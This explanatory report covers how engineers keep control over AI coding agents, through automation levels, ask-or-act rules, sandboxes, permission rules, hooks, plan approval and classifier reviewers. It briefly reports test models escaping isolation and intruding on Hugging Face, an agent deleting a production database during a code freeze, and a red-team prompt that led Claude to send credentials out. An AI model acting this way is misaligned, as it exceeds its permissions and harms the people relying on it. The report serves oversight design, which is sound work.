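# Human control over engineering agents in software development workbenches

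## What is a workbench with many agents, and what would it mean to control it?

In software engineering, a workbench is a platform that brings together the tools and records of development. Newer workbenches also run engineering agents, which are AI systems that carry out a development task over several steps, using tools such as a code editor, a compiler or a test runner. An engineer can start several agents on the same workbench, direct them and check their output. One agent may draft a design while another writes tests for it. Many workbenches also have an orchestrator, which is a program or another agent that divides the work among the agents and collects their results.

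Companies that sell or use these platforms mostly say that engineers stay in control of them. Judging that claim requires knowing which steps a software change goes through and at which of them a person can reject it.

### The route of a change

Suppose a company that takes orders online wants to limit how often each client can send them. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a design proposal from the software company JFrog, uses a small change of this kind as its worked example.

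Someone first writes the requirement, a statement of what the software must do, usually as a ticket in a tracking system. The design then specifies which part of the system will count the orders and what a client gets back once it exceeds the limit. A developer writes the source code on a separate copy, along with tests that send too many orders and check that the system refuses the surplus. Each of these recorded products, from the requirement to the test results, is an artefact. A trace link is a recorded connection between two artefacts, such as the requirement and the test that checks it.

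Other people depend on the shared code, so the developer cannot simply overwrite it. Instead, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for automatic tests and a colleague's review. Merging makes the change part of the shared code, and a later release delivers that code to users, often with many other changes. Along the way, the change meets gates, which it can pass only when stated conditions hold, such as a passing test or a person's approval. A test run or review counts as evidence when someone offers it as a reason to accept the change.

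Agents can now do part of the work at every stage. The research system *TraceDev* (2026) uses separate agents to refine the requirements, design the system, write the code and test it, and a fifth agent, the validator, to check that requirements, design and code still match. On 125 descriptions of desired software behaviour, *TraceDev* outperformed two earlier multi-agent systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT. *TraceDev* stops at running code, but companies also use agents in later stages. At the AI developer Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The software company Red Hat has automated much of the work after the merge, including documentation and the final tests of how products work together.

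In the JFrog example, the engineer tells an agent to check the company's guidelines and then add a "token bucket", a standard mechanism for limiting requests. Three agent sessions produce a commit (a saved set of changes) in just under twenty minutes. These figures are illustrative. Kainan and Hershman emphasize that the safeguards along this route assume a human author. A commit carries an author's name, and a reviewer can ask that author weeks later why the code looks as it does. The reviewer cannot go back to an agent in this way after its session ends.

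Car makers and their suppliers follow a stricter version of the same route, the V-model, which pairs each stage of specification and design with a matching stage of testing. The left arm of the V runs down from the customer's requirements through the system design to single components. The right arm runs back up, from testing single components to testing the whole system against those requirements. A change to a brake controller therefore affects many more artefacts than a change to an online shop, and engineers check it against a baseline, a fixed set of artefact versions.

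### Three kinds of workbench

The simplest kind of workbench is a console for running coding agents. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) names Devin, Claude Code, Jules and Codex as agents that aim to take a goal, such as adding a caching layer (a store that gives quick access to frequently used data), and carry out a plan of several steps across code and documentation. The paper compares them to a car that drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. Google's Antigravity is also a console. A team at Google used it to go from an idea to a prototype of the Gemini app for Mac computers in a few days, according to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026). With a console, the engineer typically supplies the goal by hand and handles the release elsewhere, so the agents do the work in between and the person who started them is usually close by.

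Platforms for the whole development lifecycle also cover earlier and later steps. Atlassian, which makes the tracking system Jira, announced "agent loops" in 2026. The software continuously scans a team's backlog for well-defined, unassigned tasks, gives each to a coding agent to carry out and test, and opens a pull request with the result. A second agent checks the pull request against the organisation's coding standards before a person sees it. People write the standards and decide whether to merge. The loops were in private early access at the time, so the announcement describes what the product should do, not how it has worked for customers.

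Red Hat defines the role of people more explicitly in the pipeline for its own AI engineering division. The pipeline has four phases (plan, build, verify and ship). Engineers approve a feature's specification at the start and review the closing pull request at the end. Red Hat designed the pipeline to run by itself in between, with fixed limits that the model cannot override and a rule that no agent reviews its own work.

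IBM's product Bob coordinates agents with different roles, from planning to operations, and lets developers set the checkpoints. IBM (2026) describes a range "from manual approvals to auto-approve by task type", so two teams using the same product can have very different degrees of control. IBM reports more than 80,000 users among its own employees and an average productivity gain of 45%, but the gain is the users' own estimate and does not measure how closely they check the agents' work.

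The remaining kind serves embedded software, the code inside a device such as a car's engine controller. Developers need the hardware, or a realistic simulation of it, to test this code. The German supplier Schaeffler uses a Virtual Engineering Workbench, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes as a single self-service portal for developer tools and for virtual or physical target devices. Engineers can start hundreds of test environments in parallel. None of this requires AI, and agents are a later addition. AWS reports that the two companies identified four promising uses of AI: explaining long requirements, helping with code, generating tests from requirements, and providing guidance that connects all the development steps.

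The vSDV Composer from AUMOVIO, formerly Continental's automotive technology business, combines virtual control units with an AI assistant. The assistant draws on more than twenty years of the company's source code and process documents, and flags possible breaches of coding rules before the formal compliance tools run. Coordination with agents from outside suppliers is still only planned, according to AWS.

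Bosch comes closest to a full team of agents in this group. *From Assistive AI to Agentic Engineering*, Milchevski's talk for the July 2026 industrial day of the German network SafeTRANS, describes a system that starts from a customer's specification and a platform baseline and works out which functions and parts of the architecture the new requirements affect. Specialised agents then propose detailed requirements, help with design decisions and code, and prepare tests at each stage of the V-model. The system records trace links and the evidence behind every proposal. Milchevski ranks such systems by delegated authority, meaning what an agent may change or carry out without asking a person. On this scale, Milchevski places Bosch's current work around the point where agents pass proposed changes from one artefact to the next under explicit human approval.

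### From code completion to teams of agents

The first widely used AI coding tools completed the line or function a programmer was typing. Chatbots came next, and programmers copied short pieces of code from the chat window into their editors. In both cases, nothing entered the code unless a person put it there.

Agents changed that, slowly at first. In October 2024 the consultancy Thoughtworks found that early tools meant to turn a ticket into a plan and a pull request did not yet do so convincingly. Six months later, Thoughtworks' *Software engineering agents* (2025) still called fully autonomous agents unconvincing but reported progress with supervised ones. These worked inside the programmer's editor, in tools such as Cursor, Cline and Windsurf. They changed several files at once, ran commands and tests, and responded to errors. Thoughtworks liked the speed but warned that better tools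 would make people complacent about the code, and it advised small tasks and disciplined review.

Anthropic reports that its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later a successor could complete tasks that take twelve hours. An engineer has little reason to watch an agent through a task that long and some reason to start several agents. Agents at Anthropic now delegate hours of work to other agents. In April 2026, Google likewise described its engineers as "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". IBM's Bob grew from 100 developers in June 2025 to tens of thousands of users ten months later.

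Google also gave the best-known figure for how much code AI now writes. In the same April statement, its chief executive Sundar Pichai put the share at 75% of all new code at the company, "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The figure for 2024 was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). (Anthropic puts its own share, for code merged in May 2026, above 80%.)

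These numbers are not an industry average. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. This measure is looser than Google's and covers an earlier period. By October 2026, Pichai considered the share of code generated by AI no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead, as Fraga (2026) reports on the Portuguese-language blog Google Discovery.

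The phrase "approved by engineers" is the more important part of Google's statement for the question of control. It establishes that a person had a role, but not how much that person could find out, refuse or stop.

### What control consists of

An engineer controls a workbench to the extent that they can decide what to accept before it takes effect, intervene while agents work, and reconstruct afterwards what the agents did and who is responsible for it. A workbench may support one of these well and another poorly.

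Approving a pull request is the familiar way to meet the test of acceptance, but it protects only the shared code. An agent can change other things before any pull request exists, for example by running a command on a live server or sending a file to an outside service. Kainan and Hershman count changes to infrastructure among the things that agents now do. For actions like these, the engineer needs a gate that comes before the agent acts.

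To intervene, a person needs a way to stop an agent and a way to learn that it needs stopping, which is easy to overlook. A stop button is little use to someone who believes the agents are still working on their tasks. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models that were supposed to stay isolated from the internet got around their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kainan and Hershman recount that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to share. Agents on an ordinary product team have less reason to attack anything, but the weakness was an ordinary one. The isolation and the limits on tools were part of the software around the models, which any company that runs agents has to set up for itself.

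Safin and Balta (2026), of the Bavarian research institute fortiss, observe that as agents do more, consequential actions become harder to attribute, audit trails harder to maintain, and errors harder to reverse before they spread. An ordinary commit record shows which lines changed, but not which model wrote them, which tools the agent called or whether anyone reviewed the result. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that would include these facts. It would have to name an accountable owner, but naming human reviewers would be optional. In their worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. Their paper specifies the components of such a system but does not report on one in operation.

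Having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee any of these abilities. An engineer might arrive in the morning to forty pull requests that agents opened overnight, all passing their tests. She reads the titles, opens two or three of the changes and approves all forty before lunch. Every change now has a human approval, yet she could not say what most of them do and would probably have approved a bad one. She had the formal power to refuse changes, but not the time or knowledge to use it. Anthropic expects this kind of pressure, because human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it. A company could respond by improving its review or by reviewing less.

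Engineers can also be absent from most steps and keep a fair amount of control. Red Hat makes this case for moving them from "in the loop", where a person approves every step, to "on the loop", where the system runs by itself and people steer at critical gates. Red Hat concedes that the older arrangement is safe but says it creates bottlenecks and does not scale. The argument has some merit, since two careful reviews may well catch more than thirty hurried ones, and an engineer who settles the specification has decided a great deal before any agent starts. But it depends on the system alerting people at the right moments, and on the final reviewer being able to understand a large change that nobody watched being made. Red Hat describes the alerts and the final review as parts of its design but gives no figures for how often either one misses a problem.

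## When should an agent recommend, and when may it act?

Red Hat lets its agents work alone between two approvals, while Bosch wants engineers to approve changes as they pass from one artefact to the next. Both companies had to decide in advance which steps an agent may only recommend and which it may carry out. Designers of undersea robots, aircraft and power plants faced the same choice long before AI agents existed, and companies still borrow from the theory those designers developed.

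### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation. At level one a person does everything. At levels two to four the computer offers options, narrows them down and suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At levels seven to nine it acts first and reports afterwards, if at all, and at level ten it ignores the person.

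Levels five and six look alike, but if the person does nothing, the machine waits at level five and proceeds at level six. A workbench that merges a pull request unless somebody objects within a day is at level six, even if its maker calls this human approval.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension to levels of automation by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level. They wanted an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing it.

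In the example of the online shop that wants to limit orders per client, the level of automation can differ between stages. An agent might search the whole code base for places that accept orders and work out by itself which of them the limit affects. It might then propose two designs and wait for an engineer to choose. Once the engineer has chosen, it might write the code and run the tests without asking anyone, but have no permission to release the result. This workbench is highly automated at gathering and analysing information and barely automated at deciding. At the acting stage, it automates writing and testing the code but not releasing it.

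Approval at the deciding stage gives little protection against mistakes at earlier stages, so an agent that only gathers information can still do harm. If the agent overlooks one of the places that accept orders, the engineer chooses between two incomplete designs, and nothing on the screen shows that they are incomplete.

Companies also vary the level by type of work. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. At one company that develops driver-assistance systems, AI had little authority over the system architecture, more over single components, and a growing role in refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). A company that modernises old business software used autonomous agents for much of that work but kept people in charge of high-stakes architectural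 decisions.

### Bosch's five levels

Milchevski adapted the older scales to engineering and defined each level by the authority delegated to the agent, not by the agent's capability. A brake controller can illustrate each level, though the details are invented.

At Level 1, Assistive AI, the system finds and summarises documents, criticises drafts and suggests alternatives. It has no authority to modify artefacts. It might flag two braking requirements that contradict each other, and an engineer would rewrite them.

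Level 2, Augmented Decision Support, introduces agents for particular tasks. They produce structured proposals that cite their sources, and engineers are responsible for accepting them. An agent might draft the corrected requirement in full and cite the relevant clause in the customer's specification.

At Level 3, Gated Workflow Agency, agents keep track of their work across linked artefacts of the V-model. They can call tools or other agents and carry a proposed change from one artefact to the next, subject to explicit human approval gates. For example, a shorter stopping distance could lead agents to propose a new system requirement, a changed design and additional tests, with an engineer giving approval along the way.

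At Level 4, engineering loops would run a bounded workflow on their own under set conditions. The agents would call in a person when they were uncertain, a change affected safety, the work departed from the prescribed process, or the evidence was insufficient. Level 5 is autonomy over the full lifecycle. Milchevski calls it a research horizon and first wants answers on accountability, the evidence for safety, and qualification, meaning the formal grounds for relying on a tool in safety-critical work.

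Bosch places its own system between Levels 2 and 3. All of this comes from the abstract of a talk, in which Bosch promises a comparison with manual work but reports no results. The abstract therefore describes how Bosch thinks about authority but gives no evidence that engineers catch more errors at one level than at another.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is probably the hardest, because the agent has to recognise when it needs a person instead of stopping at a gate whether or not anything is wrong. If it fails to recognise this, the run looks the same as a successful one.

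*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role instead: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a company can keep a very capable agent at the approver level. This scale describes the user's daily work well, but Milchevski's is easier to implement because "may not modify artefacts" translates directly into a permission setting.

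### What should decide the level

Whether an agent should recommend or act depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action, how much damage it could do, how likely later checks are to catch a mistake, and how much time and attention asking would take.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) illustrates reversibility with an agent asked to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow the instruction. The same instruction does not as clearly justify deleting it permanently. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on the action itself and how difficult it is to undo in practice, not on who authorises it. A deleted database can be recovered if there is a backup, whoever approved the deletion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts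 a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live production database despite a declared code freeze, and the data was recovered from a snapshot.

Undoing a change does not always undo its effects, so the size of the damage is a separate matter. An engineer can revert a faulty price calculation in a minute, but customers may have paid the wrong price all day.

Later checks also vary in how reliably they catch errors. A compiler finds most broken renames within seconds, while an ordinary test suite may never detect that a migration has corrupted records from ten years ago. Ghanem calls this verifiability and treats it as a main reason to allow more autonomy. Ghanem prefers deterministic tools, such as type systems and static analysers, to AI reviewers wherever they exist. However, these tools check code against a stated property and cannot show whether the requirement was right.

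*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates three drawbacks of asking a person: the interruption, the time the person needs to answer, and the delay while the task waits. Delay can rule out asking altogether. If a server is leaking data, the agent may have to isolate it before anyone can answer. For such cases, Ghanem suggests that an accountable person decide beforehand what the agent may do, allow only reversible actions, and have people audit those actions afterwards.

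### A simple rule for asking

Weighing these considerations against each other is an old idea. Classic "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which either the user or the software could take the next step, compared acting, asking and doing nothing by their expected utility, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes. A simple version for a single proposed action is that the agent should ask first when

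*p*(1 − *d*)*rL* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action contains an error, *d* the chance that automatic checks catch the error, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches it if the checks do not, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of a review. The chance that the action contains an error and the checks miss it is *p*(1 − *d*). A reviewer would catch a share *r* of those errors and save *L* each time, so the left side is the average saving from a review. Asking for a review is worthwhile if that saving exceeds *c*. Reversibility reduces *L*; with a good backup, for example, an error does less damage.

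The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | *p* | *d* | *r* | *L* | *c* | Average saving from review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 | $200 | $10 | $0.60 | Act |
| Migrate a database | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $200,000 | $10 | $1,680 | Ask |
| Migrate it with a tested backup | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $1,000 | $10 | $8.40 | Act |

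The agent is more likely to get the rename wrong than the migration. If it asked only when it doubted its own work, it would ask the engineer about the rename and run the migration without asking. The rule gives the opposite result because the checks catch most bad renames and the rest do little damage. A bad rename could do more damage if customers' own programs called the function. With the other numbers fixed, the agent should ask about the rename once the possible loss exceeds about $3,300.

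But under this rule, if reviewers catch nothing, *r* is zero and the agent should never ask for a review, however dangerous the action. The rule only compares acting with a review and acting without one, so it leaves out the option of not acting yet. Even after a review, the migration without a backup has an average loss of $1,120, which is a good reason to improve the checks before anyone approves it.

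*Proactive Service Agents* closes this gap by separately limiting the probability of a severe loss. Suppose a company tolerates at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than $100,000. The migration has a 1.4% chance of causing such a loss without a review and a 0.56% chance with one, so it should not go ahead either way. If a rehearsal on a copy of the database raised *d* from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance with a review would fall to 0.08%, and the migration could proceed.

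*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) favors a fixed rule that irreversible actions always need approval and reversible ones generally do not. This rule is easier to apply and doesn't require knowing *p*, which is hard to estimate for rare disasters. But it also requires an engineer's approval every time an agent permanently deletes a temporary file. A sensible compromise is to use the fixed rule where the possible loss is large and to estimate harms and benefits for everything else.

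### Where the numbers go wrong

The least reliable number in the rule is probably *d*, especially when one AI model writes the code and a similar model checks it. Ghanem's analysis starts from the fact that some situations are harder than others. Let *b* be the writer's chance of making a certain kind of error in a situation, and *t* the checker's chance of missing it. The share of errors that get through is the average of *b* × *t* over all situations, which equals the average of *b* times the average of *t*, plus the covariance of *b* and *t*. When the writer and the checker tend to struggle with the same situations, the covariance is positive, and a company that measures the two averages separately and multiplies them underestimates the risk.

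Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rename could cost $2,000 and that the checker misses 10% of planted errors. A review would then save $6 on average, so the agent acts. But if the ratio is 3, the checker misses 30% of the agent's own errors, a review would save $18, and the agent should have asked.

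Two 2026 experiments that Ghanem cites partly support this concern. In one, coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of them failed in the same places, particularly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. In the other, which covered 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

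The cost *c* also varies when several agents share one engineer. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each question may be worth asking, but answering one delays the other. They prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. Their alternative estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and in 864 simulated cases it cut costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, and it covers requests for missing information, not for permission. But requests for permission compete for the same attention, so $10 is probably too low a value of *c* for an engineer who directs ten agents.

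### Who should apply the rule

Pochampally's results are a reason not to rely on an agent to estimate all of this itself and decide case by case whether to ask. Ten models judged proposed actions in 156 short scenarios and could choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act than when it only had to judge. The largest drop was in Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. This model also agreed with the human annotators more often than any other, yet its willingness to act did not change in any of the twelve pairs of scenarios designed to differ in their stakes.

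The experiment does not explain the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways. In the acting version, for example, the models had to construct an action themselves instead of being shown one. There is also no clear human standard to train towards, since the three annotators, all computer-science students, were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

The three models that Pochampally tested did much better with explicit rules. When a written policy determined the right decision, they scored between 97.3% and 100%, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were clear-cut, and real policies have gaps, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a company should set an agent's level of autonomy in advance rather than leave it to the agent.

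Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, criticize teams for leaving decisions about when an agent may act implicit in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. They want teams to write these decisions down as requirements that define graduated levels of authority instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the level of authority for each class of task, at the point where expected harm balances the cost of review.

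*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a team's written policy. Agents install small updates to outside components without asking, because the team considers its tests and vulnerability scanner sufficient. They also build ordinary features on their own, but they must ask about ambiguities in the specification, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. Changes to the login system need an approved plan before work starts and a review at each step. After a quarter without incidents, the team revises its policy on updates, but it keeps the stricter rules for login changes because two of them raised serious questions. Because the policy is written down, a colleague can look up the current version and see when it changed.

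Review can also vary with the risk of the change. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) suggests that a high-risk change may need static analysis, tests from people and agents, security checks, a review by the code's owner and a trial release to a few users. A documentation change may need far less.

### When a recommendation works as an action

If an engineer accepts every proposal, the agent in effect decides what enters the shared code, and the engineer's approval only delays the change. Companies can end up in this position without intending to. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma that people approve by reflex when they get too many requests, but an agent that makes too few can do irreversible damage. When people approve by reflex, a workbench classified at Milchevski's Level 2 may in practice give its agents the authority of Level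 4.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that this has happened. An engineer who accepts 98 of 100 proposals may have read them all and rejected the only two bad ones. What matters is whether she would have rejected more if more had been bad. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluations of oversight measure what people detect, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers, since the presence of an approval button proves none of this. A company could mix faulty proposals in with the real ones and count how many its engineers reject, which would also give it a direct estimate of *r*. Ghanem favours planted errors to keep reviewers alert, and wants reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the machine's.

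An agent that edits forty files in a separate copy of the code has acted, but for everyone who depends on the shared code, it has only made a recommendation. Pull requests are convenient because they let an agent do the whole job and still leave the decision to merge to a person.

### The dispute over levels

Some specialists doubt that levels of automation are useful at all. In a 2018 debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Jamieson and Skraaning made the strongest case against them in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Levels should help designers predict how people will perform, but the supporting evidence came mostly from laboratory tasks, often with students. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of a consistent effect in the few studies with professionals or military personnel, including one of their own with nuclear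 plant operators. They also pointed to several airlines that started with rigid definitions of levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations, which cannot be ranked in a single order. A workbench has the same problem, since a team can allow agents to run tests, edit requirements or deploy software in any combination.

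Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarises other objections. Naikar argued that levels do not account for how a system changes over time, and Kirlik that designers have to allow for the ways people adapt to a system. Both points apply to code review. An engineer may read every proposal carefully in January and skim them by June, because the agent has rarely been wrong. She then has less control, even though the official level has not changed. Sheridan, who helped invent the levels, also doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as expecting design to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

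Jan Bosch and colleagues came to a similar view from software engineering. They had used their own five-level model, but after their interviews they concluded that a single scale hides more than it shows. They now describe a company along eight dimensions, including the scope of the agents' authority, the means of assurance and the way people oversee the work. They do not treat a higher level as better in itself. They hypothesize that authority should fit the other dimensions, because too much creates risk and too little creates needless friction, but they leave testing this to future studies.

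Defenders of levels of automation make a narrower claim than the one critics attack. In the 2018 debate, Endsley kept the level of automation as one variable in a broader model. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a prediction from a meta-analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well.

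Their paper answers a 2019 article in which Jamieson and Skraaning reported no such trade-off among nuclear plant operators. Wickens and colleagues object that what failed in that experiment was a plant valve, while the software assisting the operators kept working. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the automation itself fails. It also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. The operators' own ratings did fit the prediction. Wickens and colleagues concede that few studies have involved professionals in realistic settings, and they regard the question as open.

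The defenders seem to be right on this narrower point, and the failure they describe, in which a usually correct agent proposes a bad change, is the one that matters for a workbench. But most of the 18 studies tested students on laboratory tasks, not engineers reviewing code, so they give reason to suspect the same failure in software teams but not enough evidence to predict it. A level is still a useful label for what agents may do in one class of task, though we can infer little from it about how well anyone supervises them.

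An agent's level of autonomy can also change over time. *Soei* (2026) proposes a system for recording the evidence and intentions behind agents' work, with five levels that range from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level separately for each class of task by reaching set test scores, and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. The conditions for each level concern only the agent's record, so an engineer who stopped reading the agent's proposals would not trigger a demotion.

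## How does a workbench limit, stop and undo what agents do?

A level of autonomy restricts an agent only if something enforces it. Suppose the online shop wants an agent to write the limit on orders but never to deploy it. The shop could put "do not deploy" in the instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent would probably comply, but nothing would stop it if it didn't. Without credentials for the live servers, the agent could not deploy the limit, however it interpreted the instruction.

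Anthropic makes the same distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code. Instructions influence what the model attempts, while permission rules determine which actions the surrounding program carries out or refuses. A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and in some modes the program tries to enforce it. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation, and recommends a permission rule when a limit must be guaranteed.

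Limits outside the model also help when the instructions are malicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences against hostile text had nothing unusual to detect. Limits on which files and addresses the agent could reach would still have stopped it from sending the credentials.

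Many teams nevertheless seem to rely on text. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public code repositories and found explicit permissions in only 31, compared with a third of the files that configure automated builds and tests. The count for agents is rough, because formats vary and companies may keep their permissions elsewhere. But a study of a fintech company, covered in a later section, also found that most corrections to agents existed only as text.

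### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around every command an agent runs, independently of the model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for its coding agent Codex as of June 2026. On a developer's own computer, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. Even inside the folder, the version history and Codex's own settings are read-only. In the cloud version, passwords and keys are available while the machine is being set up, but the system removes them before the agent starts work.

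Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any secrets it can read, and without the file limit, it could alter files on the machine until it found a way out of the sandbox.

A good sandbox also means the agent asks for permission less often, since it can act freely inside the sandbox. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises teams whose agents ask too often to adjust the sandbox boundary before loosening the approval policy.

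Sandboxes have gaps, though. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not everything else in a session, so Anthropic tells teams that want to contain the whole session to run the entire program inside a sandbox. Files can also leave through approved network addresses. An outside report showed that this was possible in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, because the list of approved addresses had to include Anthropic's own service. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there.

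A sandbox also doesn't affect the quality of the code. An agent that stays inside one can still write an order limit that locks out the shop's best customers.

### Permission rules

The program that runs an agent enforces permission rules when the agent tries to use a tool. In Claude Code, a team can allow a type of action, require the program to ask first, or deny it. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow permission can't override a broad ban. The shop might allow the test runner, require the program to ask before the agent pushes code to the shared server, and deny the deployment tool. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) reports that GitLab offers the same three choices for its own agents and for outside agents that connect through its server.

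A rule for a shell command matches the command's text, but different text can often run the same program. Anthropic therefore says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and suggests using a sandbox when the restriction has to hold.

Developers also weaken the rules, usually to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An administrator can forbid the mode that switches off prompts, using settings that developers cannot override. This is probably worth doing before anyone writes more detailed rules.

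### Hooks

A hook is a check that the workbench runs automatically at a set point, such as just before an agent uses a tool. The shop could use one to block any edit to its payment code. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that runs before an action can block it, while one that runs after an edit can, for example, start a style checker. If the earlier hook doesn't block the action, the action still has to pass the ordinary permission rules. GitHub Copilot has similar hooks, which Koch says can approve or deny the use of a tool, scan for exposed secrets and keep an audit log.

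Most hooks are short scripts that give the same answer for the same input. But Claude Code also accepts a prompt to an AI model as a hook, and that kind of hook can make the same mistakes as any model. A team should check which kind it has before calling its hooks deterministic.

Administrators can install organisation-wide hooks that individual developers can't switch off. Because hooks are programs, attackers can also exploit them. Claude Code could previously run a hook from a newly downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust the project, a flaw Anthropic has since fixed.

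### Approval of a plan

An agent can also present a plan and wait for a person to accept it before changing anything. Koch lists this as the main control in Google's coding agent Jules. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, and in most sessions the program blocks edits to the source code until the user approves.

People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap must come from the requests themselves, since most commands are harmless and a plan can be unsatisfactory in many ways. But a plan also lets engineers decide things they can judge well, such as whether the shop should count orders per client or per address, while the fortieth request to run a script is mostly an interruption.

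Approving a plan doesn't limit the agent to that plan. In Claude Code, the user who approves a plan also chooses a mode, which determines what the agent may do from then on without asking. An engineer who reads the plan carefully and then picks the most permissive mode has controlled the design but not the agent's individual actions.

### Classifiers that decide what needs a person

The newest mechanism is a second AI model, called a classifier, that reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code calls this auto mode and now uses it by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Claude Code applies the permission rules first. Reading files and editing the project folder mostly need no review, and most other actions go to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks deployments to production, mass deletion in cloud storage, and merging a pull request that no person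 has approved. It receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the contents of files and web pages, so hostile text there can't influence it directly.

Codex has an optional equivalent, Auto-review, which reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three.

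The best argument for classifiers is that people do the same job much worse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

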